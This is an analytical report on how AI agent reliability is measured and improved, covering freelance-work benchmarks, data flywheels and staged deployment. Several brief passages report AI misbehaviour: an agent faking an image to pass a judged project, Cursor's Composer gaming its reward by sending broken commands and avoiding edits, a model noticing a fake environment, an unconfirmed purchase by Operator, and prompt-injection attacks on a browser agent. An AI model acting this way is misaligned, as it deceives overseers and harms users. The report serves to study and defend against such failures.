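Both columns cover the same sessions, but reliability looks poor in one and good in the other. The verified rate is probably too low, because useful work may leave no test or confirmation in the transcript. The looser rate includes work that someone still had to finish. Both rates rise with the user's expertise, so part of an agent's apparent reliability comes from the person directing it.

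In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, as people used Claude Code more for running software, analysing data and writing documents. More reliable code may explain part of the fall, but the growth in other uses would have reduced the share of debugging anyway. People also gave the agent more valuable work, as the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

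### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete a freelance commission without such help. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

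| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the official leaderboard. The next best models were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

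This rise can look smooth or stepped. The record doubled about every three months between October 2025 and July 2026. At that pace it would have reached about 40% in November, so Claude Fable 5.2 was almost exactly on trend. But its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so nearly all of the progress since July came from one model. A company that used only Anthropic's Fable models would have seen a plateau followed by a jump of 23 points. The doubling has to stop soon, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

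The increase came from changes to the test setup as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new setup for the July tests, in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Each project could take up to 24 hours. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

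Human judges remain important because an automated judge can greatly exaggerate progress. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the crude 3D model behind the picture to discover this. Judging such work requires skill with professional software, which agents lack.

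Longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones, so METR's method of measuring time horizons does not work here. An agent might finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The projects also omit conversations with the client and work that continues for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise with practical usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean an agent could take over a whole profession.

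In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said they had been asked to fix or finish work produced by AI, though the survey did not separate agents from other AI tools.

### What the laboratories report about their own work

AI companies can test agents on real research that outsiders never see, but they also choose the tasks and define success. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. That would put the agents' success rate without help at less than half the reported rate.

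Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's measurements as showing that the 80% time horizon has stayed flat at about 15 minutes. This is compatible with OpenAI's report that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, to 46%, if agents improved on long tasks but not on short ones. For example, if success stayed at 80% on 15-minute tasks and rose from 23% to 46% on three-hour tasks, METR's logistic formula implies that the 50% horizon grew from about one hour to 2.3 hours while the 80% horizon did not change. Progress would then look rapid to someone who can retry failed tasks, but someone who needs dependable work would see a plateau.

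Anthropic's figures rose much faster. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Such a rating can also make gradual change look sudden. If Claude's role grows gradually in many projects, none of them counts until Claude's part is large enough to be called leading, and then many may start counting within a few months.

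OpenAI counted interventions in runs that succeeded, and Anthropic rated how much of the work Claude directed, so neither figure measures how often an unsupervised agent would succeed. To compare the two, an outside team would need the same task records and one set of rules.

### Adoption by large firms

Companies are adopting agents faster than they are reporting financial benefits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of survey respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

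These answers describe what companies are doing but don't measure reliability, since a firm can expand its use of an agent while still having someone check every result. The flat profit figure also doesn't show that agents failed to improve. Savings may be too small to notice in a large company's accounts, or the cost of checking and reorganising work may cancel them out for a time.

### Why the measures disagree

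An agent's success rate can vary widely depending on whether tasks completed with human help count. For example, a company might give its expense agent 100 claims. The agent could complete 40 alone and another 45 after a clerk answers a question or corrects an error, leaving 15 for the clerk to redo.

| What someone measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims completed without help | 40% |
| Claims completed with or without help | 85% |
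| Successful claims that needed help | 53% |
| Claims on which the company uses the agent | 100% |

The first figure is like what a benchmark without a human helper would report, and the second is what a study of users might report. The third is similar to OpenAI's statistic, and a survey of adoption captures the fact behind the fourth. None of the four figures measures outcome consistency, which here means whether the agent would complete the same 40 claims again tomorrow.

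Giving credit for unfinished work creates another gap, as on OSWorld 2.0. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fully passes 45.9% of tasks but scores 77.4% when partial work counts. The partial-credit score is a reasonable guide to how much work an assistant can save an expert who finishes the job, but the full pass rate is more relevant if nobody will check the result.

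METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, meaning it would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. At the time, only about 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes, but that figure measures how long Claude worked, not how long a person would have taken. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't by itself show how much autonomy people are withholding.

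People also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which can hide the improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy claims and 50% of hard ones, and a department gives it four easy claims for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 82%. A better agent succeeds on 95% of easy claims and 70% of hard ones, so the department gives it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 82.5%. The better agent succeeds more often on both kinds of claim, but the department's records show a plateau. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, though fixed tasks eventually become too easy or stop resembling the work people want done.

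## Can data from use make improvement smoother?

Real use keeps producing new tasks, so developers who train on data from it are not limited to a fixed set of tasks. A data flywheel is a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the system, and the better system attracts more use. Such a loop could make progress faster, smoother, or both. For example, it could double the average rate of improvement while most of the gains still came in a few large jumps.

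Most agents do not yet learn from use. A typical computer-use agent is released with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It then discards everything it experiences, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Rollout Is All You Get*.

### How the loop works and where it breaks

Suppose the expense agent claims the same taxi fare twice. To learn from this, the developer first needs a record of the run, including the user's request, every screenshot and every action. But the record may not show that the agent made a mistake. If a clerk notices the duplicate a week later and corrects it in the accounts system, the run still looks like a success in the agent's log.

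The developer then has to decide whether the run succeeded. People cannot check millions of runs, so another model does most of the judging. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge for an agent that operates phones and computers. The judge sorts runs into successes, model failures and environment failures, such as a lost network connection, and it agreed with experts on 92.8% of 666 cases. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) tested a judge on 300 runs that people had labelled. That judge scored 83.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed successes and false ones, and it marked a relatively high share of failed runs as successes.

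A judge's mistakes matter more as the agent improves. The table assumes 10,000 claims and a judge that is right 92.8% of the time on both successes and failures.

| Agent's success rate | Failures the judge catches | Successes it wrongly flags | Share of flagged claims that really failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,640 | 360 | 93% |
| 90% | 928 | 648 | 59% |
| 99% | 93 | 713 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 9 | 719 | 1% |

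At 99% reliability, someone would have to check about 800 flagged claims to find 93 real failures.

Next, the developer has to find the step that went wrong. The duplicate fare may appear on the form at step 40 because the agent opened the wrong email at step 4. Alibaba uses a model to mark the steps that advanced the task, the point where the agent began to reconsider, and the steps that brought it back on course. This lets the agent learn from the good parts of a failed run. Training on steps chosen this way worked at least as well as training on whole runs that a program had verified.

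A developer can turn the failing step into a demonstration, a reward or a practice environment. In a demonstration, a person or a model supplies the right action. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026), from the phone maker Honor, automates this with models that flag wrong actions, propose better ones and feed them back into training. Training with rewards makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. To build a practice environment, the developer copies the expense portal, adds two similar taxi receipts and writes a program to check the result. Any of these methods can train the wrong behavior. For example, an agent that loses reward for claiming duplicate fares might stop claiming taxi fares altogether.

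Retraining can also damage existing skills. *CGL* (2026) addresses the trade-off between adapting quickly to new apps and keeping old skills. When ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 on 15 computer games, the model's average score rose from 44% to 60% of the human level, but the model got worse at three of the games. Alibaba found that mixing in problems a model could already solve best protected its general abilities, because problems it failed pulled the training in other directions.

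Before release, the developer checks the new version for such losses. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its code-suggestion tool and evaluates them with offline tests, use by its own staff and live experiments. Small losses of reliability are still easy to miss. Suppose one version fails on 0.1% of claims and the next on 0.2%. The developer would need about 23,500 claims with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

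The new version makes different mistakes from the old one. Much of the recorded data therefore no longer describes the agent in use, and the developer has to start collecting again.

### Tesla's data engine

Karpathy called Tesla's version of this loop the "data engine". At a company event in April 2019, he gave the example of a bicycle mounted on the back of a car. Tesla's neural network detected two objects, although a driver should treat them as one. Engineers collected similar images from the fleet, and people labelled each car and its bicycle as a single object. The engineers then retrained the network.

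Some recordings need no human labels. To train a network to predict when another car would cut in, Tesla collected recordings of cars changing lanes. A program could go back a second or two in each recording and label the car as about to cut in, because the rest of the recording showed it doing so. Tesla then ran the network in "shadow mode", where it made predictions without controlling the car, and used its mistakes in the next round of training.

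In a June 2021 conference talk, Karpathy described using the data engine to replace radar with cameras. Engineers wrote 221 triggers, rules for when a car should save a recording, such as when camera and radar disagreed. After seven rounds in shadow mode, they had about a million clips of roughly ten seconds each.

Tesla had two advantages that a computer-use agent usually lacks. A human driver was already doing the task while the software ran in the background, and the outcome of a lane change is clear within seconds. Yet Tesla first offered rides with no employee on board in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo, which had a far smaller fleet. This suggests that a huge supply of data is not enough by itself, though the companies differ in too many other ways, including sensors and maps, for the comparison to show how much fleet data helps.

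### Cursor's fast loops

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published figures for two training loops that use live users' responses. One improves Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab is not an agent, but its loop is unusually fast. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. If requests arrive at an even rate, that is 25 to 33 million per step.

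The reward teaches Tab when to stay silent. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours suggestions with at least that chance. The method uses the current version's suggestions to estimate how to change the model. After each change, Cursor has to give users the new version to get fresh data, which is why it releases so often.

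The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If 28% is a relative increase, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. This is useful, but it is more like better judgement about when to act than a new ability.

Cursor's other loop trains Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that took about five hours in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it.

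| Measure in a live comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These are the company's own results, without margins of error. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many updates produced them, so readers cannot calculate the gain per update.

Composer also learned to collect reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to sustain with real users, who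 complain when their work does not get done. That holds for failures users notice, but an expense agent can get the same approval for a subtly wrong claim as for a correct one.

### Computer-use agents that train on their own runs

Much of the published work on computer use relies on practice rather than live users. In 2024, DigiRL trained a small model to operate simulated Android phones. Its success rate was 17.7% after training on human demonstrations and 67.2% after it had also learned from its own attempts. WebRL, from the same year, created new practice tasks from those its agent had failed, and raised one open model's success rate on a set of website tasks from 4.8% to 42.4%. This kind of learning uses resets and many parallel attempts before deployment, as Wang, Gu and colleagues note, but an agent filing a user's only expense claim can't reset the task or try it many times in parallel.

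ByteDance applied the idea on a larger scale to UI-TARS-2. In each cycle, the latest model attempts tasks on thousands of virtual machines. Good runs go into the later stage of training, which teaches specific tasks, and weaker ones go into an earlier stage, which teaches general knowledge. Human annotators also correct the model as it works. At each step the model proposes actions, and the annotator accepts one or substitutes a better one. The corrections therefore cover situations the current model gets into, which recordings of experts often miss.

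The published scores allow a rough check on where the gains arose.

| Test | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2 before its final reinforcement learning | UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 42.5% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.2% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (website tasks) | 75.8% | 83.7% | 88.2% |

On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, almost all the improvement came from the last stage, in which the model practised mostly on browser tasks, although data from earlier cycles may have prepared it for that stage. The earlier stages brought a large gain only on website tasks, which were closest to the practice tasks.

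Alibaba's more recent loop automates more of the work. Models analyse each failure, group the failures by cause and write new tasks aimed at the most common weaknesses. The loop can run up to 10,000 simulated environments at once. But Alibaba concluded that current models cannot manage the whole process reliably, and people still have to monitor it and correct errors.

### Learning on the job

Two projects from 2026 come closer to having agents learn from deployment itself. SOLO, the method in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, lets an agent update itself as it works through a stream of tasks, with only one attempt each time a task comes up. Nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded, so a separate model judges each run, and the agent learns from the runs that appear successful. When a run fails, other models look for a smaller task that the agent did complete along the way, such as finding the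 right receipt, and the agent learns from that part. Without these partial successes, the agent improved only about a third as much.

Wang, Gu and colleagues compared the learning agent with a frozen copy on the same tasks in the same order. Across two small models and three sets of tasks, learning raised success rates by three to six percentage points, for example from 20.8% to 25.8%. In the main experiments with one of the models, only 51% to 66% of the website runs that the judge accepted were real successes. The agent still improved, probably because even failed runs contain many correct steps.

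When the agent's own model did all the judging, success on one set of website tasks still rose from 20.1% to 24.2%, so the gain did not depend entirely on a stronger judge. Each task came up only three times, though, and the researchers did not test longer periods. They warn that an agent without any outside check can drift. A simpler version, which copied its own past actions exactly, took longer with each round until three-quarters of its runs on one set hit the step limit. A malicious web page could also lead the judge to approve a harmful action, which the agent would then learn to repeat.

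*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses what happens after each of an agent's actions as feedback. If a user replies that the agent should have checked a file first, the reply is evidence of a failure and contains a correction. The method uses a second model to turn such replies into scores and short hints, then trains the agent to respond without a hint as it would have with one. When the agent learned from three kinds of user together, it adapted to each in about ten sessions.

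Another model played all the users, though, and their wishes were simple. The teaching assistant, for instance, wanted longer feedback, and the student wanted homework without the formatting typical of AI. This is evidence that an agent can quickly learn a preference that comes up in every session, but it is little help in predicting how use would affect errors that come up once a year.

### Substitutes for user data

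Developers without many users need other sources. Even those with many users may lack the right to train on what happens on their screens.

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' recordings | exact actions, sometimes with spoken reasons | enough volume, and often the real stakes of a task |
| Screen video | many examples of people using software | exact clicks and key presses, and often the person's goal |
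| Employees' recorded work | real files, habits and deadlines | variety, freely given consent and the agent's own mistakes |
| Simulated software | unlimited attempts, resets and automatic scoring | unexpected changes and real consequences |
| Simulated users | cheap replies and corrections | the ways real people depart from the simulation |

Recordings made by contractors are expensive. *OS-Wizard* (2026) notes that recordings of computer use are much harder to obtain than ordinary text or images. ByteDance installed a tool on annotators' own computers to record their normal work, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. It had first asked them to add their reasons afterwards, but this failed because they could not reconstruct what they had been thinking. ByteDance also recruited novices to work out unfamiliar tasks, since experts rarely demonstrate how to recover from confusion.

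Screen video is abundant, but a tutorial rarely records every click, and its maker has usually cut out the mistakes. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) trains agents on how one screen changes into the next, without needing to know the user's goal. An employer that records its own staff also gets the goal and the exact actions. But employees may find it hard to refuse to be recorded, and a model trained on one company's portal may learn patterns that fail at another company.

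Simulation can provide a large volume of data. *Safactory* (2026) used simulated desktops to produce 10,496 recorded runs, but these average only about 15 steps, whereas some agents take hundreds of steps on the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Where few recordings exist, OS-Wizard lets an agent explore specialised programs with the help of their manuals. Simulated phones leave out pop-ups, permission requests, unreliable networks and apps that change without notice. Alibaba found the difference between simulated and real phones so large that it added more than 100 real ones with over 150 apps.

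Software is still easier to simulate than its users, as Jackson and colleagues note. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by building them from real logs of people working with coding agents, so somebody still has to collect the logs. Even in a realistic simulation, a model may not behave as it would in real use. Cursor's Federico Cassano, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

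### Faster progress or smoother progress?

A release every five hours is about 1,750 releases a year. If all improvement came from the loop, no single release would change much, and users would see performance rise nearly continuously. Most agents also improve when their developers adopt a new base model, so the loop's effect depends on how the two kinds of gain combine.

Suppose a developer adopts a new base model every four months, each of which raises its agent's score on some test by eight points, and training on data from use adds half a point every month.

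| Case | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4, new model | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Loop's gains add to the new model's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 30 |
| New model would have brought the same gains anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 24 |

In the middle case, the loop speeds up progress by a quarter, but the monthly jump at the new release is slightly larger than before. In the last case, the loop smooths progress a little without speeding it up. The loop would have to supply most of the total gain to make progress both faster and much smoother.

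The evidence suggests that data loops have so far improved agents less than new models have. SOLO's gains equal roughly one and a half to three months of average progress on OSWorld, measured in log-odds, though this comparison is crude because the tests and models differ. In September 2025, UI-TARS-2 scored five points more on OSWorld than its predecessor, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predecessor by 14 points with a limit of 50 steps. Anthropic may also have used data from its users, so this second comparison is between UI-TARS-2's published loop and a whole model release, and doesn't isolate the effect of user data.

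Switching to a new base model can also erase some of the gains from a training loop. The developer can reuse recorded tasks, tests and judges, but not the weight changes made to the old model. However, large gains do not always require a new base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open model it used for Composer 2, and calls the new version a substantial improvement. It credits larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

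Progress within a loop can be uneven. As UI-TARS-2 practised its 15 games, the average reward rose steadily, but scores on many individual games rose in steps. They jumped when the agent mastered a subgoal, then stayed level until it mastered the next. On some games, scores stopped improving or temporarily fell. Someone using the agent for only one game would have seen those jumps even if it had been updated frequently.

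Learning from use slows as failures become rarer, because each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes far more use than the last. Common training methods run a task several times and learn from the differences between runs, which are scarce when almost every run succeeds. A group of eight runs, the size used in Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests on general agents, has a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure if the agent succeeds half the time. That chance falls to 57% at 90% success, about 8% at 99%, and less than 1% at 99.9%. Developers can concentrate on harder tasks, as Alibaba does, but they first have to know which tasks are hard.

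Alibaba's figures for individual actions also suggest that rare cases lag. Clicking, dragging, typing and other frequent actions made up 80% of its agent's original data and scored 88.3%, while rarer ones, such as asking the user a question, scored 71.5%. In one stage of training, Alibaba then doubled the share of rare actions to about 40%. The score for rare actions rose to 77.9%, and the score for frequent ones rose to 92.3%. The shortfall from a perfect score therefore fell by only 22% for rare actions, compared with 34% for frequent ones.

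Failures that are already rare in the data become rarer when users stop giving the agent the tasks that cause them. Suppose an expense agent handles 200 claims in foreign currency a month and gets 40% of them wrong, which gives the developer 80 failures to learn from. If the accounts department notices and sends 95% of these claims to a clerk, only four failures a month remain. The agent's overall success rate rises because its remaining claims are easier, but its ability with foreign currency stalls. When a new base model handles such claims well, users send them to the agent again, and the developer has new data to learn from. Data from use then reinforces a step in ability that began with the new model.

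Long tasks yield less feedback. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect people to check on future agents only every few hours or less often. The researchers expect this feedback to be clearer because the user will judge a finished result. But one verdict on a three-hour task reveals little about which of several hundred steps to change, and a user who glances at the result may approve a mistake.

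Privacy restrictions remove more data from some tasks than from others. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* warns that both screenshots and users' instructions can contain private details, and calls for explicit consent and careful handling. A screenshot taken while an agent files an expense claim may show a bank balance or a hospital visit. If a developer excludes such runs, its agent may improve quickly at booking meetings but slowly at finance and health care, where reliability matters most.

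### Isolating the effect of the loop

To measure what user data contributes, a developer could start with three identical copies of an agent. One would train on users' runs, another would train on the same amount of simulated or contracted data with the same computing power, and the third would get no further training. The developer would assign users to the copies at random and test all three on new tasks, including rare ones. Comparing the average gains of the two trained copies would show whether user data speeds progress. To see whether it also smooths progress, the developer would compare how much those gains varied from month to month, preferably over a period that included a new base model.

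No published study here meets all of these conditions.

| Work | Real users | Comparison | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | yes | live A/B test | whether other training would have helped as much |
| UI-TARS-2 | no, apart from paid annotators | earlier model and earlier training stage | how much each part of the loop contributed |
| OpenClaw-RL | simulated | other ways of learning from the same feedback | whether it reduces failures in real work |
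| SOLO | no | frozen copy on identical tasks | whether the gain lasts, or appears with real errands |

SOLO comes closest to showing how learning from use affects the speed of improvement, because its two agents differ only in whether they learn. Its record is too short to show whether improvement is smooth. In two of the six pairings of model and task set, the learning agent was ahead in the first round. In two others, it pulled ahead mainly when the same tasks were repeated. The phone tasks produced too few successes to compare the agents.

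Cursor already has much of what it would need to run the missing experiment, including real users, live comparisons and frequent updates. It could keep a small group of users on a frozen version for several months while the others received each update. A third group, whose version was trained only on simulated work, would separate the effect of user data from that of further training. Some users would get a worse product, and Cursor would have to do a second training run, which may explain why companies tend to publish comparisons between versions instead.

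## Can releasing agents in stages make improvement smoother?

In a staged deployment, developers expand an agent's role in stages by giving it more users, tasks or freedom to act, and they begin each stage only if the results of the last one were good enough. Staging can control how suddenly people encounter new abilities and new kinds of failure, though it does little to make the agent's ability grow more evenly.

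### Ways to limit an agent

An accounts department could introduce its expense agent in five stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the department learns | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently | prepares each claim while a clerk does the real one | how often the two claims match | what the agent does after its own mistakes |
| Suggesting only | shows the clerk a draft | which parts the clerk changes | errors the clerk overlooks |
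| Acting after approval | fills in the portal and asks before submitting | how the agent copes with live software | errors the clerk approves out of habit |
| Acting alone on reversible tasks | submits claims that the department can still cancel | how often the agent fails without a check | failures in work that nobody can undo |
| Widening | takes on more employees, larger sums or another country's rules | whether its reliability carries over | failures too rare to have appeared yet |

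Running an agent silently, as Tesla did with its software in shadow mode, puts nobody at risk but reveals little about long tasks. Suppose the agent would have opened the wrong email at step 4. The clerk opens the right one, so the developer never learns where the agent's mistake would have led. The developer could find out by letting the agent continue in a copy of the portal, but only if the copy is realistic.

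An agent can start working alone earlier on reversible tasks because mistakes there cost less. If a failure costs $50, skipping a $2 check saves money only when the agent is more than 96% reliable. If someone can cancel a wrong claim for $5, that threshold falls to 60%, but only if somebody notices the mistake before the payment goes out.

### How much one stage shows about the next

By the 3/n rule, an agent that has completed 1,000 claims without a serious failure probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of them. If its true failure rate is right at that limit, it will make about 30 serious failures in the next 10,000 claims. If it makes none, the limit falls to about 0.03%, and the department can try 100,000 claims at the same risk.

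More generally, after n runs without a failure, the next m runs could include up to about 3m/n failures on average. A department can therefore reduce the risk by taking smaller steps, but it will need more of them. The table assumes that no failures occur at any stage and that the number of claims in each later stage is the same multiple of the total from all earlier stages.

| Next stage after 1,000 claims | Failures it could bring | Stages needed to reach a million claims |
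|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims | about 3 | 10 |
| 3,000 claims | about 9 | 5 |
| 10,000 claims | about 30 | 3 |

A department that notices failures at once can stop the agent long before the thirtieth failure. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the first failure comes after about 333 claims on average. But if auditors take a month to find a wrong payment and the agent handles 10,000 claims a month, all 30 failures may happen before anyone knows about the first. Each stage should therefore last longer than it usually takes to discover a failure.

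The calculation also assumes that the next stage's tasks resemble those of the last. Suppose the first 1,000 claims were all in dollars, and a fifth of the next 10,000 are in foreign currencies. If the agent gets 5% of the foreign-currency claims seriously wrong, that alone will cause 100 failures, more than three times the calculated limit.

### Waymo's operating area in California

Waymo has expanded in California through a long series of official stages. The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them.

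California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service. Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles. Driving that far without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so, whereas American drivers in 2013 had a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case that the company must also submit, which is a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

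The commission issues separate permits for free and paid rides, with and without a safety driver. Waymo got the first of these four permits in July 2019 and the last, for paid driverless rides, in August 2023.

A company's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it has designed its cars to drive, including places, roads, speeds and weather. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a request to the California Public Utilities Commission, shows that few of these conditions still limit its cars. They may drive without a driver on all types of road, at any legal speed, at any hour and in rain or fog, but not when snow or ice is widespread. Waymo can set tighter limits at particular times or places. The main remaining official limit is geography. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the date each new area opened to paid driverless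 rides.

| Area | DMV approval | Request to the commission | Commission approval | Time from request to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | – | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 8 weeks |
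| San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state | November 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6½ months |

The last review took longer partly because the commission's staff wanted more information. San Diego's public transport agency had objected to the expansion because it feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked San Francisco's streets in the December 2025 power cut. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of this review, but in May they asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions and kept children from riding alone. Experience in one city can therefore affect what a company has to show before it enters the next.

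The August approval expanded Waymo's permitted area in one large step, but Waymo's use of that area grew gradually. The approval covered 18 counties and let Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego while it continued to validate its technology in Sacramento. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 2 September Waymo began opening rides in San Diego to some of the people who had signed up.

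### Claude for Chrome and Operator

Anthropic used permissions to limit Claude for Chrome, a browser agent which it began piloting in August 2025. Its main worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent mistakes them for the user's. Anthropic gives the example of an email with invisible instructions to forward confidential messages.

Anthropic let users choose which websites Claude could access, blocked it from some kinds of site, and designed it to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. When the agent worked autonomously, these and other protections cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea. Anthropic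 did not recommend the autonomous setting. It said it still had to fix some vulnerabilities before general release, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

Anthropic later opened the pilot to all subscribers on its Max plan. By 2026, Claude could take actions it judged lower-risk without asking, and this was the default in the side panel for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in internal tests. That rate is more than a hundred times lower than in the earlier tests, but Anthropic has changed the attacks, so the old and new tests probably weren't equally hard. Even at 0.08%, an agent that faced 1,000 independent attacks would have a 55% chance of falling for at least one.

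OpenAI also began with a small group when it released Operator, offering it as a research preview to American subscribers on its most expensive ChatGPT plan. It trained the agent to ask before placing an order or sending an email, but this did not prevent the unconfirmed purchase that Rabanser and colleagues cite. A permission rule is weaker if it relies on the agent's judgement. It would be harder for the agent to get around a harness that blocks payment until the user confirms.

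### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code originally asked users before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who approve many actions eventually stop paying close attention. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users now approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

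A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. The site Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after at least 50 requests. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during the session. People let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check. Anthropic was testing its own product, so an independent test would be valuable.

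Anthropic introduced the automated check in stages too. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first preview to March and the release to all users to July. In August the company made the check the default on most individual and team plans, but Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on. Teams and Enterprise customers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may come from the kind of programmer who adopts it.

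Habitual approval also makes the results of a stage misleading. Suppose the expense agent gets 2% of claims wrong and the clerk catches mistakes as rarely as people in the test caught dangerous commands. The clerk will reject fewer than three claims in 1,000, so the agent will appear 99.7% reliable when it is 98% reliable. A department could detect this by planting known errors among the claims, as Anthropic did with commands, and measuring how many the clerk finds.

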